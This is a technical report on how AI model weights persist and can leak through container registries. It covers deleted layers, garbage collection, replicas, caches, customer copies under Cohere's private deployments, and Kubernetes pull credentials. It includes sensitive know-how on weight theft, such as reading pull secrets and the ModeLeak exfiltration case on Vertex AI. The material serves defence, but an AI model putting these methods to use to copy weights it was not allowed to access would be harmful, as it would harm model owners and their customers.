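Later surveys used different samples and definitions, so their results don't form a trend. GitGuardian scanned about 15 million Docker Hub images in late 2024 and found possible secrets in 3 million. It tested 500,000 of the secrets and confirmed that 100,000 still worked, in about 1% of the images. Of the working secrets, 97% were in the layers rather than the configuration file. That figure includes files still visible in the running container, so it is weak evidence of how often people delete a file but leave it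 in a lower layer.

Large companies make these mistakes too. In *I Didn't Register for This*, Bernstein (2025) audited more than 3,000 images for the security company Tenable and found nearly 3,000 embedded secrets. Google had published the images in 32 repositories. One image can contain many secrets, so these totals don't show what share of the images had any. According to the BSides Las Vegas conference abstract of the same title (2025), some of the images were not meant for public use, but every Google Cloud user could read them.

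The most recent survey, *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (Pagani and Ivanov, 2026), is also the most cautious about what counts as a leak. Pagani and Ivanov scanned 350 TB of layers from more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, chosen mainly for their popularity or links to large organisations. They searched each layer separately to recover files that later layers had deleted. Of 98,816 possible secrets, they confirmed 199 as working credentials, but they could test only some types, and more than 50,000 of the candidates came from seven files of application data. Some exposed tokens had entered images through the `.git` directory, which a line like `COPY . .` includes unless the `.dockerignore` file excludes it. Pagani and Ivanov recommend ignore files and multi-stage builds to keep such tokens out.

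These studies support the view that builders publish files by mistake and that layers preserve them, but they don't measure how often this happens with weights. A 14 GB model is harder to overlook than a key of a few kilobytes, because it slows the build and visibly enlarges the image. But the machine-learning images that Jebari and colleagues built averaged 10.27 GB, so a developer might not notice another gigabyte or two. An adapter, a small set of weights that modifies a larger model, can be under 100 MB and would be even easier to miss.

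The surveys would probably not have detected weights anyway. Dahlmanns and colleagues searched for text patterns typical of keys. GitGuardian scanned mainly text files, and only in layers smaller than 45 MB. It did observe that some layers contained machine-learning models and reached 150 GB, so people do put models in public images. Many of those models were probably public already, and GitGuardian did not check whether their owners had meant to publish them.

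The samples also came from registries open to the public. A company with valuable weights is more likely to use a registry that requires a login, where the same mistake would expose the model to a smaller group: the employees, contractors or customers who can pull the image. But the leak would be harder to repair than a leaked password, because the owner can't cancel weights that someone has already copied. Passwords and other credentials can be cancelled, although Flare's *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* reports that developers often removed leaked credentials from their images but in 75% of cases did not cancel them.

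Leaked credentials can also lead to private weights. Of the 199 credentials that Pagani and Ivanov confirmed were working, 23 were access tokens for Hugging Face, where companies store private and public models. The researchers generally could not tell what each token allowed, but one with read access to a private repository would let anyone who found it download the model, even if the image contained no weights.

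## How a registry stores layers and what deleting an image removes

Released models, exported build caches and images pushed by mistake are all stored in a registry as blobs. In registry software, "delete" can mean four operations: removing a tag, removing a manifest, removing a blob, or freeing the disk space. An owner can do the first three and still have all 14 GB of weights in storage.

### Four kinds of deletion

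Distribution is an open-source registry program that many organisations run themselves, and Harbor is built on it. It keeps one store of blobs for all its repositories. Each repository has small link files, each naming a digest that the repository may serve. Tags are also small records. When a client requests a layer, Distribution looks for the repository's link, then sends the data from the shared store.

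| What the owner deletes | What a client with pull access can still download | Weights in storage? |
|---|---|---|
| The tag | The whole image, using the manifest's digest | Yes |
| The manifest | Each layer, using the layer's digest | Yes |
| The blob | Nothing from this repository, but the same layer from any other repository that links to it | Yes |
| Unreferenced data, through garbage collection | Nothing, unless the registry has cached the data | No, apart from backups |

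iximiuz Labs' *Purge an Accidentally Pushed Image From a Container Registry*, a training exercise, goes through these operations in order. A team has pushed a debug build containing private credentials, and the learner must make it impossible to download without damaging the repository's other images. Deleting the tag removes the build from the list of tags, but anyone with a login who knows the digest can still pull it. Nobody can guess a digest, but many people may have a record of it, because digests appear in deployment files, build logs and the image lists of nodes. Moving a tag to a new image leaves the old one in the same state.

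Some registries can't delete a single tag. A registry can reject requests to delete a tag and still pass OCI's conformance tests. OpenStack's *Delete Image Tags in the Docker Registry* warns that deleting one tag in OpenStack's registry also deletes every other tag in the same repository that has the same digest. In its example, two tags in a test repository and one in a production repository share a digest. Deleting either test tag removes both, but the production tag still points to the same image.

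Once the owner deletes the manifest, an ordinary pull fails because the client has no list of layers to fetch. A client that already has a layer's digest can still request that layer directly. iximiuz Labs tells learners to write down the layer digests before deleting the manifest, so they can check afterward that the layers are gone. Images built for several types of processor have an extra manifest, called an index, that points to one manifest per type, and the owner has to delete those as well.

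Deleting a blob removes the repository's link to it. The developers who added this feature to Distribution called it a "soft delete" because the data stays in the shared store. The repository stops serving the layer, so any other image in that repository that needs it stops working. Deletion by digest is off by default, according to Distribution's configuration guide, so an owner's request to delete a manifest or blob fails unless the setting has been changed.

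Two flaws disclosed in 2026 show that a registry's settings and responses are not always reliable. Docker Scout's security database describes one of them, CVE-2026-41888, which let clients remove tags even when the operator had disabled deletion. An image could disappear from the tag list while all its data remained in the registry.

The other flaw could undo a deletion. NVD's *CVE-2026-35172*, from the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions of Distribution before 3.1.0 that had deletion enabled and used Redis, an in-memory database, to cache information about blobs. If repositories A and B both contained the weights layer and the operator deleted it from A, Distribution cleared the cache's general record of the layer but not its record that A contained it. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-35172*, repository A correctly reported the layer as unknown until somebody requested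 it from B. That request restored the general record, and because the record for A remained, the layer became readable from A again.

An operator who tested A straight after the deletion would have seen the expected error. But if A was open to many people and B was restricted, the next legitimate download from B would have exposed the weights to everyone who could read A. An owner removing a valuable layer should therefore repeat the test after someone has downloaded the layer from another repository.

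### Mark-and-sweep garbage collection

Only garbage collection frees the space. Distribution's *Garbage collection* recommends it for saving disk space and for cases where the owner needs certain layers to be gone for security reasons. An administrator has to start it with a command on the registry's own machine. The method is called mark and sweep, and an early version 3 of the program published by Distribution carries it out as follows:

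1. The collector goes through every repository and lists its manifests.
2. It adds each manifest's digest to a set of marked digests, along with the digest of everything that the manifest refers to.
3. If the administrator has chosen the option `--delete-untagged`, the collector leaves manifests without a tag unmarked and puts them on a list for removal.
4. When it has been through all the repositories, it removes the manifests on that list.
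5. It then goes through every blob in the shared store and deletes those whose digests are not in the marked set.

The garbage collector builds one marked set for the whole registry, so it keeps a layer if any manifest in any repository references it. It doesn't count references or check a layer's age, and it can't distinguish manifests that a team still uses from forgotten ones.

Without the option in step 3, the collector keeps the layers of an untagged manifest just as it keeps those of a tagged one, so an owner who deletes only the tag and then runs the collector with default settings frees no storage. With the option on, that early version could delete manifests and layers from a multi-processor image still in use, because the image's tag points to the index and the manifests below it have no tags of their own. An administrator can catch both errors with a dry run, which lists what the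 collector would delete without deleting it.

The Distribution project advises administrators to make the registry read-only or stop it during garbage collection. A client uploads the manifest last, so a collector that runs during an upload may delete the new layers. This is more likely with large models, since a 14 GB layer takes much longer to upload than a few megabytes of code. Having to block uploads gives administrators a good reason to run the collector rarely, and deleted weights stay on the disk until the next run.

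iximiuz Labs notes that even after garbage collection, a registry may keep serving a deleted blob from its cache until the administrator restarts the registry. The underlying storage can also hold copies that the collector can't remove, such as old file versions in a cloud bucket or nightly disk backups.

### Deleting one of two releases that share weights

In the two releases from earlier, v2 fixes a bug in the server program and reuses the weights layer of v1. If the server layer is 2 GB in each release, the registry stores 18 GB in total.

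| Blob | Size | Listed in v1 | Listed in v2 | After deleting v1 and collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old server layer | 2 GB | Yes | No | Deleted |
| New server layer | 2 GB | No | Yes | Kept |
| Weights layer | 14 GB | Yes | Yes | Kept |

The team deletes the tag v1, deletes the manifest by its digest, and then runs the collector. The collector marks everything listed in v2's manifest as in use, including the weights. It then deletes v1's manifest, configuration file and server layer, which frees 2 GB of the 16 GB image.

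Keeping the weights layer is the right result if the model is still in service. It causes trouble when the team later retires the model, sees v1 marked as deleted in its notes, and assumes the weights are gone. The registry removes the weights only after the team deletes v2 and every other manifest that lists the layer, then runs garbage collection again. If the team deletes the weights blob directly while v2 is still running, the next new node to pull v2 will fail to start.

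Suppose v2's build file starts from the v1 image and copies a new model's weights over the old file. The old weights remain in a lower layer, as a deleted file would, and v2's manifest lists that layer, so deleting v1 frees only a few kilobytes. To remove the old weights, the team has to rebuild v2 from the plain server image and then delete both v1 and the first v2.

### Retention in hosted registries

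The OCI standard doesn't specify when a registry must remove anything. In a GitHub discussion of the standard, *garbage-collection clarification needed*, one contributor says that its developers deliberately left such policies to each registry, "possibly to an extreme". Most registries will not delete a blob that a manifest refers to, and a tag commonly protects a manifest from deletion, but registries' rules otherwise differ.

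#### Untagged images and lifecycle rules

Amazon ECR, Google Artifact Registry and Azure Container Registry all keep untagged images by default until the owner deletes them or sets a rule to delete them. ECR's lifecycle rules can select images by age or number. Artifact Registry has similar clean-up rules, so Google has stopped maintaining its separate tool for deleting untagged images, according to ecosyste.ms' *GCR Cleaner*. Azure can delete untagged manifests after a chosen number of days. In Harbor, retention rules determine which tags to keep, and a separate garbage collection job frees the space.

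Teams usually write cleanup rules to control storage costs, and the rules often miss retired models. A rule that deletes untagged images doesn't delete a model that still has its v1 tag. If a rule keeps the ten newest images, the last ten stay indefinitely once the team retires the model and stops pushing to that repository. A rule based on age avoids this, but may also remove an old release that is still in service.

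Bump.sh's *Delete image manifest*, a copy of Docker Hub's interface documentation, states that Docker Hub rejects requests to delete a manifest while a tag or another image refers to it. The owner has to remove the tags first, and a script that ignores the error message would leave the manifest in place.

GitGuardian tested how long a removed layer stays available. In autumn 2024 it pushed a small image containing a fake database password to four registries, rebuilt the image without the password, and pushed the new version under the same tag. It then requested the old layer by its digest. One registry removed the layer after 17 days. Docker Hub, GitHub's registry and ECR were still serving it after a month, when the test ended.

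GitGuardian attributes the delay to slow garbage collection and calls the leftovers "zombie layers", meaning layers that no manifest refers to. A simpler explanation for at least some of the results is that pushing a new image under an old tag normally leaves the old manifest in the registry without a tag, where it still protects its layers from garbage collection. The registries may have been following their retention rules, in which case waiting longer would have made no difference. The test used one small image on each service, so it can't give a typical retention time, but it does show that replacing a tagged image is not a way to withdraw it.

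ECR has a setting that stops anyone from moving a tag to a different image. When GitGuardian tried to move a tag with this setting on in the same test, ECR rejected the new manifest as intended, but it had already accepted the layers. A failed push of a model could therefore leave 14 GB of weights in the registry that belong to no listed image.

#### Soft delete, archives and slow collection

Some services keep deleted images for a time so that owners can reverse a mistake. Azure offers this as an optional soft-delete setting. Red Hat's Quay registry runs garbage collection automatically, but by default it holds deleted data for 14 days first. If an administrator turns collection off, Quay keeps all unreferenced layers. During the recovery period, anyone with permission to restore images can still restore a withdrawn model.

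ECR also has a cheaper archive tier for images that nobody has used recently. Clients can't pull an archived image until someone restores it, which reduces casual access. But the archived image still contains the full weights, so a lifecycle rule that archives old images can preserve a model the team meant to discard.

Collection can also fall behind on very large registries. A developer on GitHub found that when Harbor stores its data in Amazon S3, deleting one manifest makes the registry read every tag in the repository to find those that refer to it. In a repository with hundreds of thousands of images, that means hundreds of thousands of reads for each deletion. Harbor already has this information in its database, and the developer proposed using it instead. Until a collection job finishes, an administrator can't assume that the deleted layers are gone.

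#### Layers shared across repositories

Customers seldom see how a hosted registry shares identical layers between repositories. Chainguard's *GitHub Container Registry private repos sometimes… weren’t* describes how an engineer pulling images from GitHub's registry noticed a response header that showed where the storage system had copied the data from. Some headers listed repositories belonging to unrelated organisations, and some of those repositories appeared to be private.

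The bug leaked names but did not expose the contents of private layers. Judging by the headers, though, the registry can serve a layer from one repository using data uploaded to another. Deleting a layer from one repository removes access through that repository, but the owner can't infer that the provider has erased the data. For private weights, this should matter only if another repository contains the identical layer, for example because a colleague copied the image to a second project.

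### The orphaned layers of Google Container Registry

Google Container Registry was Google's main image registry before Artifact Registry. Google closed it in stages during 2025 (Google Cloud, *Prepare for Container Registry shutdown*), and it stopped accepting new images on March 18. The layers remained after the shutdown because they were in the customers' own storage.

Google Cloud's *Transition from Container Registry* explains that when a customer pushed a first image, Container Registry created a Cloud Storage bucket in the customer's project. The customer set pull permissions on that bucket, and they applied to every image in it. To publish one image, a company had to make the whole bucket readable, including any private images its staff had pushed to the same registry address. Artifact Registry doesn't keep buckets in customers' projects and allows separate permissions for each repository.

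From 2017, Google kept the tags and manifests in its own database and only the layers in the buckets, according to Google Cloud's notices. Closing the registry therefore removed the front end but left the layers in the buckets with whatever permissions the customer had set, so a public bucket stayed public.

An open bucket is easier to search than a registry whose tags have been deleted, because a visitor to the registry needs to know a digest. Google's usual role for reading a bucket also allows listing its files, so a visitor can see each layer's name and size and download any of them with an ordinary web request. The visitor has no manifest to show which image a layer came from, but the file names inside the layer are a good guide. For example, a 14 GB layer containing `/models/model.safetensors` clearly holds model weights.

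The migration made these buckets easy to overlook. Google redirected old image addresses to Artifact Registry, so customers' software continued to work. While the redirection is on, deleting an image at its old address deletes the copy in Artifact Registry but leaves the one in the bucket, according to Google Cloud's clean-up guide. Disabling the old service doesn't delete the images either, and Google Cloud continues to charge for storing them. To remove them, the customer has to delete the bucket. Depending on the bucket's settings, someone may be able to recover it for a while afterwards.

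Google also provided a tool that lists projects still connected to the old registry. A customer who ran it quoted the output in *Delete redirected Container Registry buckets*, a post on Google's community forum. For a redirected project that still had its buckets, the tool reported that "no further action is required" and suggested deleting the buckets to reduce costs. Google Cloud's documentation uses the same category. The software does keep running without further action, but this advice gives a customer with a small storage bill little reason to check whether the bucket is public.

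A security researcher has reported more than 3,000 of these registries open to anonymous access since May 2023, about 35% of them (over 1,000) containing working credentials. The report has circulated as a repost, and Google's shutdown documents give no count to compare it with, so the figures are only a rough indication of scale. May 2023 is almost two years before the shutdown, so customers had opened the buckets while the service was still running. The shutdown then took away an obvious opportunity to notice that the buckets were public.

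Surveys of other open registries make a number in the thousands plausible. *Secrets at Sea* (2025), a conference presentation, reports about 4,500 exposed registries containing 225,000 images, and 18% of those images leaked secrets. It reports leaks in 2,269 registries, or 60%, which implies that only about 3,800 could be assessed. Two years earlier, Dahlmanns and colleagues found 8,076 open registries. Those studies looked at registry servers that answered requests from the internet, not at leftover buckets, and they counted secrets differently, so the percentages don't show whether Google's customers were more or less careful than others.

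None of the exposed Google layers is publicly known to have held model weights, but the researcher's figures cover only secrets. Some customers probably stored models there, as others did on Docker Hub, but it is unclear whether any private models were in a public bucket. Any weights in the old buckets date from March 2025 or earlier, and most general-purpose models of that age now have little commercial value. A model fine-tuned on confidential records could still be sensitive, because people can sometimes extract parts of the training data from the weights.

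Owners may have trouble telling whether anyone took a copy. Container Registry kept no audit log of its own, so there may be no record of who downloaded the layers unless the customer had separately turned on access logging for the bucket.

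## Registry replicas, caching mirrors and copies held by customers

Deleting a model image from the registry where it was first pushed may leave copies in other registries. The owner may have set up replication, a caching registry may have kept the image after fetching it, or somebody may have copied it by hand into an isolated network. Tools such as Dragonfly can also move layers directly between nodes. Whoever runs the second registry, possibly a different team or company, usually decides who may pull the copy and how long it is kept.

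### Replication between regions and accounts

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, and a company that serves a model in several regions often keeps a registry in each. AWS (2025) recommends this because nodes start sooner when they pull from a nearby registry, and because distant copies help with backup and disaster recovery. Microsoft notes that if one region fails, pulls and pushes continue through the others. Local pulls also avoid the charge for moving data between regions, which adds up when every new node downloads 14 GB.

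An owner can have ECR replicate images to up to 25 destinations, each a region or another customer's account, according to AWS's *Private image replication in Amazon ECR*. Most images arrive within 30 minutes of the push. Deleting the original image or removing the replication rule doesn't delete the replicas, so AWS tells customers to delete them by hand.

Suppose a team pushes the 14 GB weights layer in one region and replicates it to three others, for a total of 56 GB. After the team deletes the image at the source and ECR frees the space, the other three registries still hold 42 GB and serve the model. Lifecycle rules at the source do not affect these replicas, and by default ECR does not copy lifecycle rules or access policies to them. An owner can prepare a template that applies such settings to each new replica repository. Without one, the replicas stay until someone at the destination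 deletes them or writes a lifecycle rule there.

ECR normally copies only images that someone pushes or restores after replication is turned on. AWS now also describes a "replication backfill" for older images, which its earlier wording did not mention. A team that remembers the old behaviour may therefore wrongly assume that its older models never left the first region. If someone restores a retired model from the archive at the source, ECR also copies it to the destinations as if it were new.

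Azure Container Registry treats all replicas as parts of one registry, with a single set of credentials, roles and network rules. A new replica receives everything already in the registry. Deletions spread to every replica, but not immediately. Microsoft's *aks enabled by azure arc* warns that until a deletion reaches a region, pulls there can still return the deleted content, but it gives no typical delay. An owner can stop Azure from routing ordinary requests to a replica, but that replica still receives new images. Clients can also still pull from it through its regional address if the owner has enabled one.

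A model is easier to withdraw from Azure than from ECR because deleting an image in Azure removes it from every region. This also applies to accidental deletions, so the owner needs a separate backup to recover the image. ECR gives better protection against mistakes because the replicas survive if an administrator deletes the wrong image.

Harbor's *Creating a Replication Rule* describes rules that run manually, on a schedule, or in response to events such as a push. Only event-based rules can replicate deletions, and only if the administrator has selected an option to delete remote copies.

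| | ECR | Azure Container Registry | Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does deleting at the source delete the replicas? | No | Yes, after a delay | Only under an event-based rule with the deletion option on |
| Does replication include older images? | Only through backfill or a restore from the archive | Yes | Yes in a manual or scheduled run; an event-based rule waits for a push or a new tag |
| Whose access and retention rules apply? | The destination's | One shared configuration | The destination's |

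Replicas can be hard to find by name. Harbor can shorten a repository's path as it copies, so that `a/b/c/d/img` becomes `namespace/img` at the destination. ECR keeps the repository name, but if the destination forbids reusing a tag and already has that tag on another image, the replica may arrive untagged. Searching by digest finds the replica in both cases. Harbor also lets the destination's administrator set up a rule that fetches images from a remote registry, and the source's list of replication rules does not show these copies.

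### Pull-through caches

A pull-through cache copies an image only when a node requests it. The cache downloads the image from the source registry, keeps a copy and passes it on. Companies use these caches to speed up pulls and to stay within public registries' download limits. AWS's *Amazon ECR announces ECR to ECR pull through cache* (2025) presents caching between two private registries as a way to save storage, because each region keeps only the images it has used. A team with many old models can end up with far fewer copies this way than with replication.

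The cache usually has its own login to the source registry. Container Registry, a hosted service built on Harbor and unrelated to Google's former product, warns administrators that anyone with access to a cache project can pull any image from the source registry. If the cache's login covers a private model, every user of the cache can pull that model too. The source registry sends the weights layer to the cache once, and its log doesn't include later downloads from the cache, even if fifty nodes download the layer.

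Deleting an image at the source does not delete the cached copy. Whether clients can still pull that copy depends on how the operator configured the cache. Harbor's *Configure Proxy Cache* explains that Harbor checks the source for the latest manifest on each later request for a cached image, before serving anything. NumSpot, a cloud provider with a managed Harbor service, states that its cache keeps serving an image after the owner deletes it upstream, and also when the source is unavailable. Container Registry returns an error by default if it can't reach the source, but an administrator can set it to serve the cached copy instead. An error therefore doesn't show that the weights are gone, since changing the setting later can make them available again.

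If the source's owner revokes the cache's login, the cache can't fetch new images, but the layers it already has stay on its disk. Users log in to the cache with separate credentials, which the source's owner can't revoke. The cache may keep serving its copy or refuse, depending on whether it treats a rejected login like an unavailable source. An operator can test this by revoking the cache's login for a harmless test image and then trying to pull that image from the cache.

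Retention varies even among services that run the same software. OVHcloud reports that Harbor gives each new cache project a seven-day retention policy. Container Registry creates no such policy, so it keeps every version of every image until the customer writes a rule. Version 3.8 of Red Hat's Quay expires cached images after a day by default, but each pull restarts that period, so a model that new nodes pull daily never expires. Red Hat says Quay hides expired images before deleting them from storage.

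### Copying into isolated networks

Banks, hospitals and government agencies run some systems in air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection. Clusters there can't pull images from an outside registry, so staff have to bring them in. NVIDIA's *Image Mirroring* sets out the usual steps for its cloud-function platform. The customer downloads each image with an API key, renames it to point to their own registry, and uploads it. The examples cover ECR and Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud service, with a sample address in Beijing. These images contain platform software, but the same commands work for any image, including those that contain weights.

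The copy in the customer's own registry is independent of the original, so the customer's cluster will continue to pull from it even if NVIDIA cancels the API key. As with NVIDIA's model downloads, the transfer can leave further copies on the machine that fetched the image and on any drive used to carry it. If a tool recompresses the layers during the transfer, their digests won't match the original owner's list.

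### Cohere's private deployments

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, delivers proprietary models to customers this way. The main advantage is that a company that may not send records abroad, or outside its own network, can run the model where the records are kept. The model can run with no outside connection. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* lists compliance with data protection rules among the benefits, along with fine-tuning on private data and the use of the customer's own hardware where cloud GPUs are scarce.

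A Cohere customer first receives a licence key and a list of containers, according to *Private Deployment*. The images come through a registry run by Replicated, a company that distributes software for other vendors. Cohere's guide *Deploying Models in Private Environments* tells the customer to enter the licence ID as both the username and the password, so anyone who obtains the ID can log in. The guide's script writes the ID to Docker's configuration file in base64, which anyone can decode without a key. For Kubernetes, the customer turns the same file into an image pull secret.

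The guide says that after a successful pull, customers can "re-tag and replicate this image" anywhere they want, and that they can copy every image in the registry into an air-gapped environment. Cohere's *Single Container on Private Clouds*, an edition for an older version of its interface, permits replication only "within the scope of your license". Following the instructions in either edition puts a complete image in a registry that Cohere doesn't run.

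Cohere's documents indicate that the images contain the weights. Cohere (2025) writes in its security framework that "our models are bundled via containers". The steps in its *AWS Private Deployment Guide (EC2 and EKS)* fit this. The customer pulls an image named after one particular model, starts it, and sends it a request, without downloading a separate weights file or attaching a disk that contains one. The server could still download the weights as it starts, but an air-gapped machine has nowhere to download them from. Cohere might encrypt the weights within the image, though its guides mention no decryption key. If it does, the container must be able to decrypt them without contacting Cohere, so the customer must also have whatever the container needs to do that.

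### What the vendor can enforce after delivery

Cohere can stop a customer from pulling more images. Replicated's *Distribute Commercial AI Applications to Secure Enterprise Environments* advertises registry controls that limit each customer to the models its licence covers. Once a licence ends, these controls can block updates and new models, but they don't affect images already in the customer's registry. Cohere's framework states that the company has no access to the customer's computing environment in a private deployment. Cohere therefore can't search for copies there or delete them.

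Cohere relies mainly on the contract to control copies held by customers. Its July 2026 licence agreement for customers who buy through a partner bars them from passing the models to third parties or using them from Russia, China, Iran and four other countries. When the licence ends, the customer has five days to delete the models and must certify the deletion if Cohere asks. Cohere can audit the customer on ten days' notice during the licence and for a year afterwards.

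These terms give a large company good reason to comply, since it has money and a reputation to lose. Complying within five days may still be difficult. A customer that replicated the image through ECR has to delete it separately in each region, then remove it from any caches and from its nodes' disks. Registries can also be slow to remove old layers. In GitGuardian's test, ECR still served a replaced layer a month later. A customer could certify deletion in good faith and overlook a copy. An auditor can inspect the systems the customer knows about, but can't establish that no employee took the file home.

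The contract does little against an outside thief, who is not bound by it. It makes the customer solely responsible for the security of its environment, so the weights are only as well protected as each customer's environment. Cohere also reserves the right to build in measures that detect or prevent unauthorised use. One such measure would be an expiry date in the server program, which could work without a network. It would not stop someone who extracts the weights and writes or adapts another program to run them.

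Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's output or weights, which could help a vendor recognise a stolen model in use. It doesn't prevent copying, and it can identify which customer's copy leaked only if each customer's copy has a different mark. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* states that its hosted service in the European Union offers only watermarked versions of supported text models. Cohere's guides to private deployment don't describe a watermark.

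Model Vault is also Cohere's alternative to handing over the weights. Cohere runs the model on machines reserved for one customer, in the United States, the European Union or Canada, and the customer sends requests over the network. In the encrypted version, neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read those requests, which removes one of the main reasons for wanting a private copy. So far Cohere offers that version only in the United States, so customers whose data must stay in Europe can't use it. Customers with air-gapped networks can't use either version and still need the container.

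## The credentials that allow an image to be pulled

A registry that holds private images normally requires a login, whether it is the original, a replica or a customer's own copy. In a Kubernetes cluster, most of these logins belong to machines, because new nodes pull images without a person present. Anyone who obtains such a login can download the model. The damage depends on how many repositories the login covers and how long it stays valid. Kubernetes' methods for supplying logins differ greatly on both.

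### An authenticated pull, step by step

Suppose the 14 GB model image is in a private repository called `models/chat`. The pod's definition names the image and an image pull secret, a Kubernetes object that contains the registry login. From step 3 onward, the exchange with the registry follows Docker's *Registry authentication*.

1. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a node that doesn't have the image. The kubelet there fetches the pull secret from the cluster's API server, the program that stores and serves all the cluster's records.
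2. The kubelet finds the logins in the secret that match the image's address and passes them to the container runtime. If several match, it tries them in turn.
3. The runtime requests the image without a login. The registry refuses, and its reply gives the address of an authorization service and the permission needed, `repository:models/chat:pull`.
4. The runtime sends the username and password to the authorization service and requests that permission.
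5. The service checks what the account may do and returns a bearer token, a string that works for whoever has it. The token covers only actions that the runtime requested and the account is allowed to perform.
6. The runtime repeats its request with the token. The registry checks the token, then sends the manifest and the layers.

The token in this example covers one repository. It expires after 60 seconds unless the service sets a longer lifetime, and Docker's sample token lasts an hour. The login, by contrast, can obtain new tokens at any time for every repository the account can read. A client can also request a refresh token, which never expires and can obtain tokens for other repositories.

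Even a 60-second token may be enough to steal a model, since a fast connection can deliver the 14 GB layer in about 45 seconds.

### What an image pull secret contains

Once decoded, a pull secret is a short piece of text. This one uses the sample login from Kubernetes' *Secrets*:

```
{"auths": {"registry.example": {
  "username": "tiger",
  "password": "pass1234",
  "auth": "dGlnZXI6cGFzczEyMzQ="}}}
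```

The `auth` value is `tiger:pass1234` in base64, a way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters. Kubernetes encodes the whole text in base64 again when it stores the secret. A standard command on most computers reverses the encoding. The Kubernetes documentation describes the value as "obscured but not secret".

By default, the cluster's database also stores secrets without encryption. An administrator can turn encryption on, which protects the secrets in a stolen backup of the database, but the API server still returns the readable secret to anyone with permission to request it.

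That permission usually depends on the namespace, a named division of a cluster that companies often assign to one team or application. A pod can refer only to pull secrets in its own namespace, so a model that runs in five namespaces needs five copies of the login. Several groups can get at each copy:

- Anyone with permission to list the secrets in a namespace can read all of them.
- Anyone who can create a pod there can attach any of the namespace's secrets to it as a file and read the contents. Permission to create a Deployment, an object that creates pods, has the same effect.
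- A privileged container, which has nearly all the powers of the node's administrator, can read every secret in use on that node.

Someone who can create pods may not need the password. They can start a pod from the private image with a command that copies the weights elsewhere, and the kubelet will use the pull secret to pull the image. To protect a private model, the team therefore has to limit both who can read secrets and who can create pods in the model's namespace. Limiting pod creation is easier if the model has its own namespace.

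An outsider who breaks into the model server through a software flaw can read the weights of the model in that container, but doesn't automatically get the pull secret that gives access to the other models. The kubelet uses the secret to pull the image and doesn't pass it to the container unless the pod's definition also attaches it as a file.

### Other ways to supply the login

An administrator can attach a pull secret to a service account, and Kubernetes then adds it to every new pod that uses the account. Attaching it to a namespace's default account covers every pod that doesn't name another account. Developers no longer have to remember to include the secret, but more pods can pull the private model without anyone having decided that they should. Attaching the secret doesn't change the login or how long it lasts.

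A second option is to put the login in a configuration file on each node, where it works for any pod on that node, in any namespace. This login usually has to cover every private image the node might run. It is also hard to replace, because a cluster with 100 nodes has 100 copies.

The third option is a credential provider, a plugin that the kubelet runs on each node when it needs a login. Kubernetes calls this the most robust method, though it requires changing the kubelet's configuration. henrikgerdes.me's *Improving OnPrem Kubernetes & making it feel like managed k8s* (2024) explains that the plugin for ECR uses its machine's cloud role to request a short-lived token. The node then needs no stored registry password. With the sample settings in Kubernetes' *Configure a kubelet image credential provider*, the kubelet keeps the ECR credential in memory for 12 hours unless the plugin specifies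 another period.

The cloud role belongs to the machine, however, so any pod on the node can use the images that the role can pull. An attacker who controls the node can also request a new token whenever the old one expires. In some clusters, pods can contact the cloud metadata service that gives the machine its credentials, so an ordinary pod may be able to request tokens too.

#### Service-account tokens

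Kubernetes' *KEP-4412* (2024), a design document, proposes giving the plugin the pod's identity instead of the node's. The kubelet obtains a short-lived token for the pod's service account and passes it to the plugin, which exchanges it for a registry credential. The registry can then let the chat model's service account pull only the chat model. The token also specifies its intended recipient, and administrators can restrict which recipients a kubelet may request tokens for.

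This is particularly useful for registries outside the large clouds. Cloudsmith's *Goodbye Image Pull Secrets Hello Kubernetes Credential Providers* notes that a node on AWS could exchange its cloud identity for an ECR token, but not for a token from Cloudsmith, an independent registry company. JFrog's *Level Up Your Container Security* describes a plugin for JFrog's registry that, on AWS, can use the pod's service account instead of the node's identity.

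The kubelet can cache the registry credential for one service-account token or for the whole service account, in which case all pods under that account can share it. A plugin can turn caching off, but the kubelet then has to generate a token and run the plugin for every pull.

The feature reached beta in version 1.34 (Kubernetes, 2025) and has been on by default since then. It was not among the 16 features that became stable in version 1.37 in August 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026), and the current Kubernetes feature list still marks it as beta. "On by default" means only that the kubelet accepts the new settings. An administrator still has to install and configure a compatible plugin. Until then, an upgraded cluster keeps using its existing logins.

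| Source of the login | Images that one stolen credential opens | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pull secret named in the pod | All that the registry account can read | Until it expires or someone cancels it, often years |
| Pull secret attached to a service account | The same | The same |
| Login file on every node | All that the nodes' shared account can read, often every private image in the cluster | The same |
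| Plugin using the node's cloud role | All that the role can read | Hours for a copied token; as long as the attacker controls the node |
| Plugin using the pod's service account | All that the registry allows that service account to read | The lifetime set by the registry or plugin; longer if the attacker can act as the service account |

For every credential in the table, the registry's permissions determine how many images it can pull. A pull secret can give access to one repository or a thousand, and a service-account token gives access to the whole registry if the company grants that access to every service account.

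Short lifetimes help most when a thief finds a credential some time after it was issued, for example in an old backup. They help much less when the thief is ready to use it immediately. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary office connection, the 14 GB layer takes about 19 minutes to download. A one-hour token allows enough time for that, and a 12-hour token allows enough for 38 models of the same size.

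### Vertex AI identities that could read too much

On Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models, an overly broad pull permission could let one malicious model copy the others in the same customer's project. *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in the researchers' own test project. Google has since fixed the flaws.

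Vertex AI runs deployed models in a tenant project, a separate area of the cloud that Google manages for the customer. The researchers trained an ordinary model, exported it and found a settings file that named its serving image. They replaced that image with one that gave them a remote command line, then imported and deployed the altered model. In a real attack, someone could publish such a model and wait for a data scientist at the target company to deploy it.

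The malicious program ran under a service account that Vertex AI used for online prediction. The researchers could read a great deal with this account, but in the Kubernetes clusters they could not create, change or delete anything, or run commands in other containers. They found three clusters in the tenant project, obtained credentials for them and listed their pods. Each pod's record named its image, so they also learned where to find the images of other models.

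The tag in the pod's record did not work for a download, so the researchers looked up the image's digest. They then used the service account's token to pull the image from outside the container and save it as an archive. They repeated this for other deployments and found they could download the images of every deployed model in the project. Vertex AI had put each deployment's image in its own repository, but this gave no protection because one account could read every repository.

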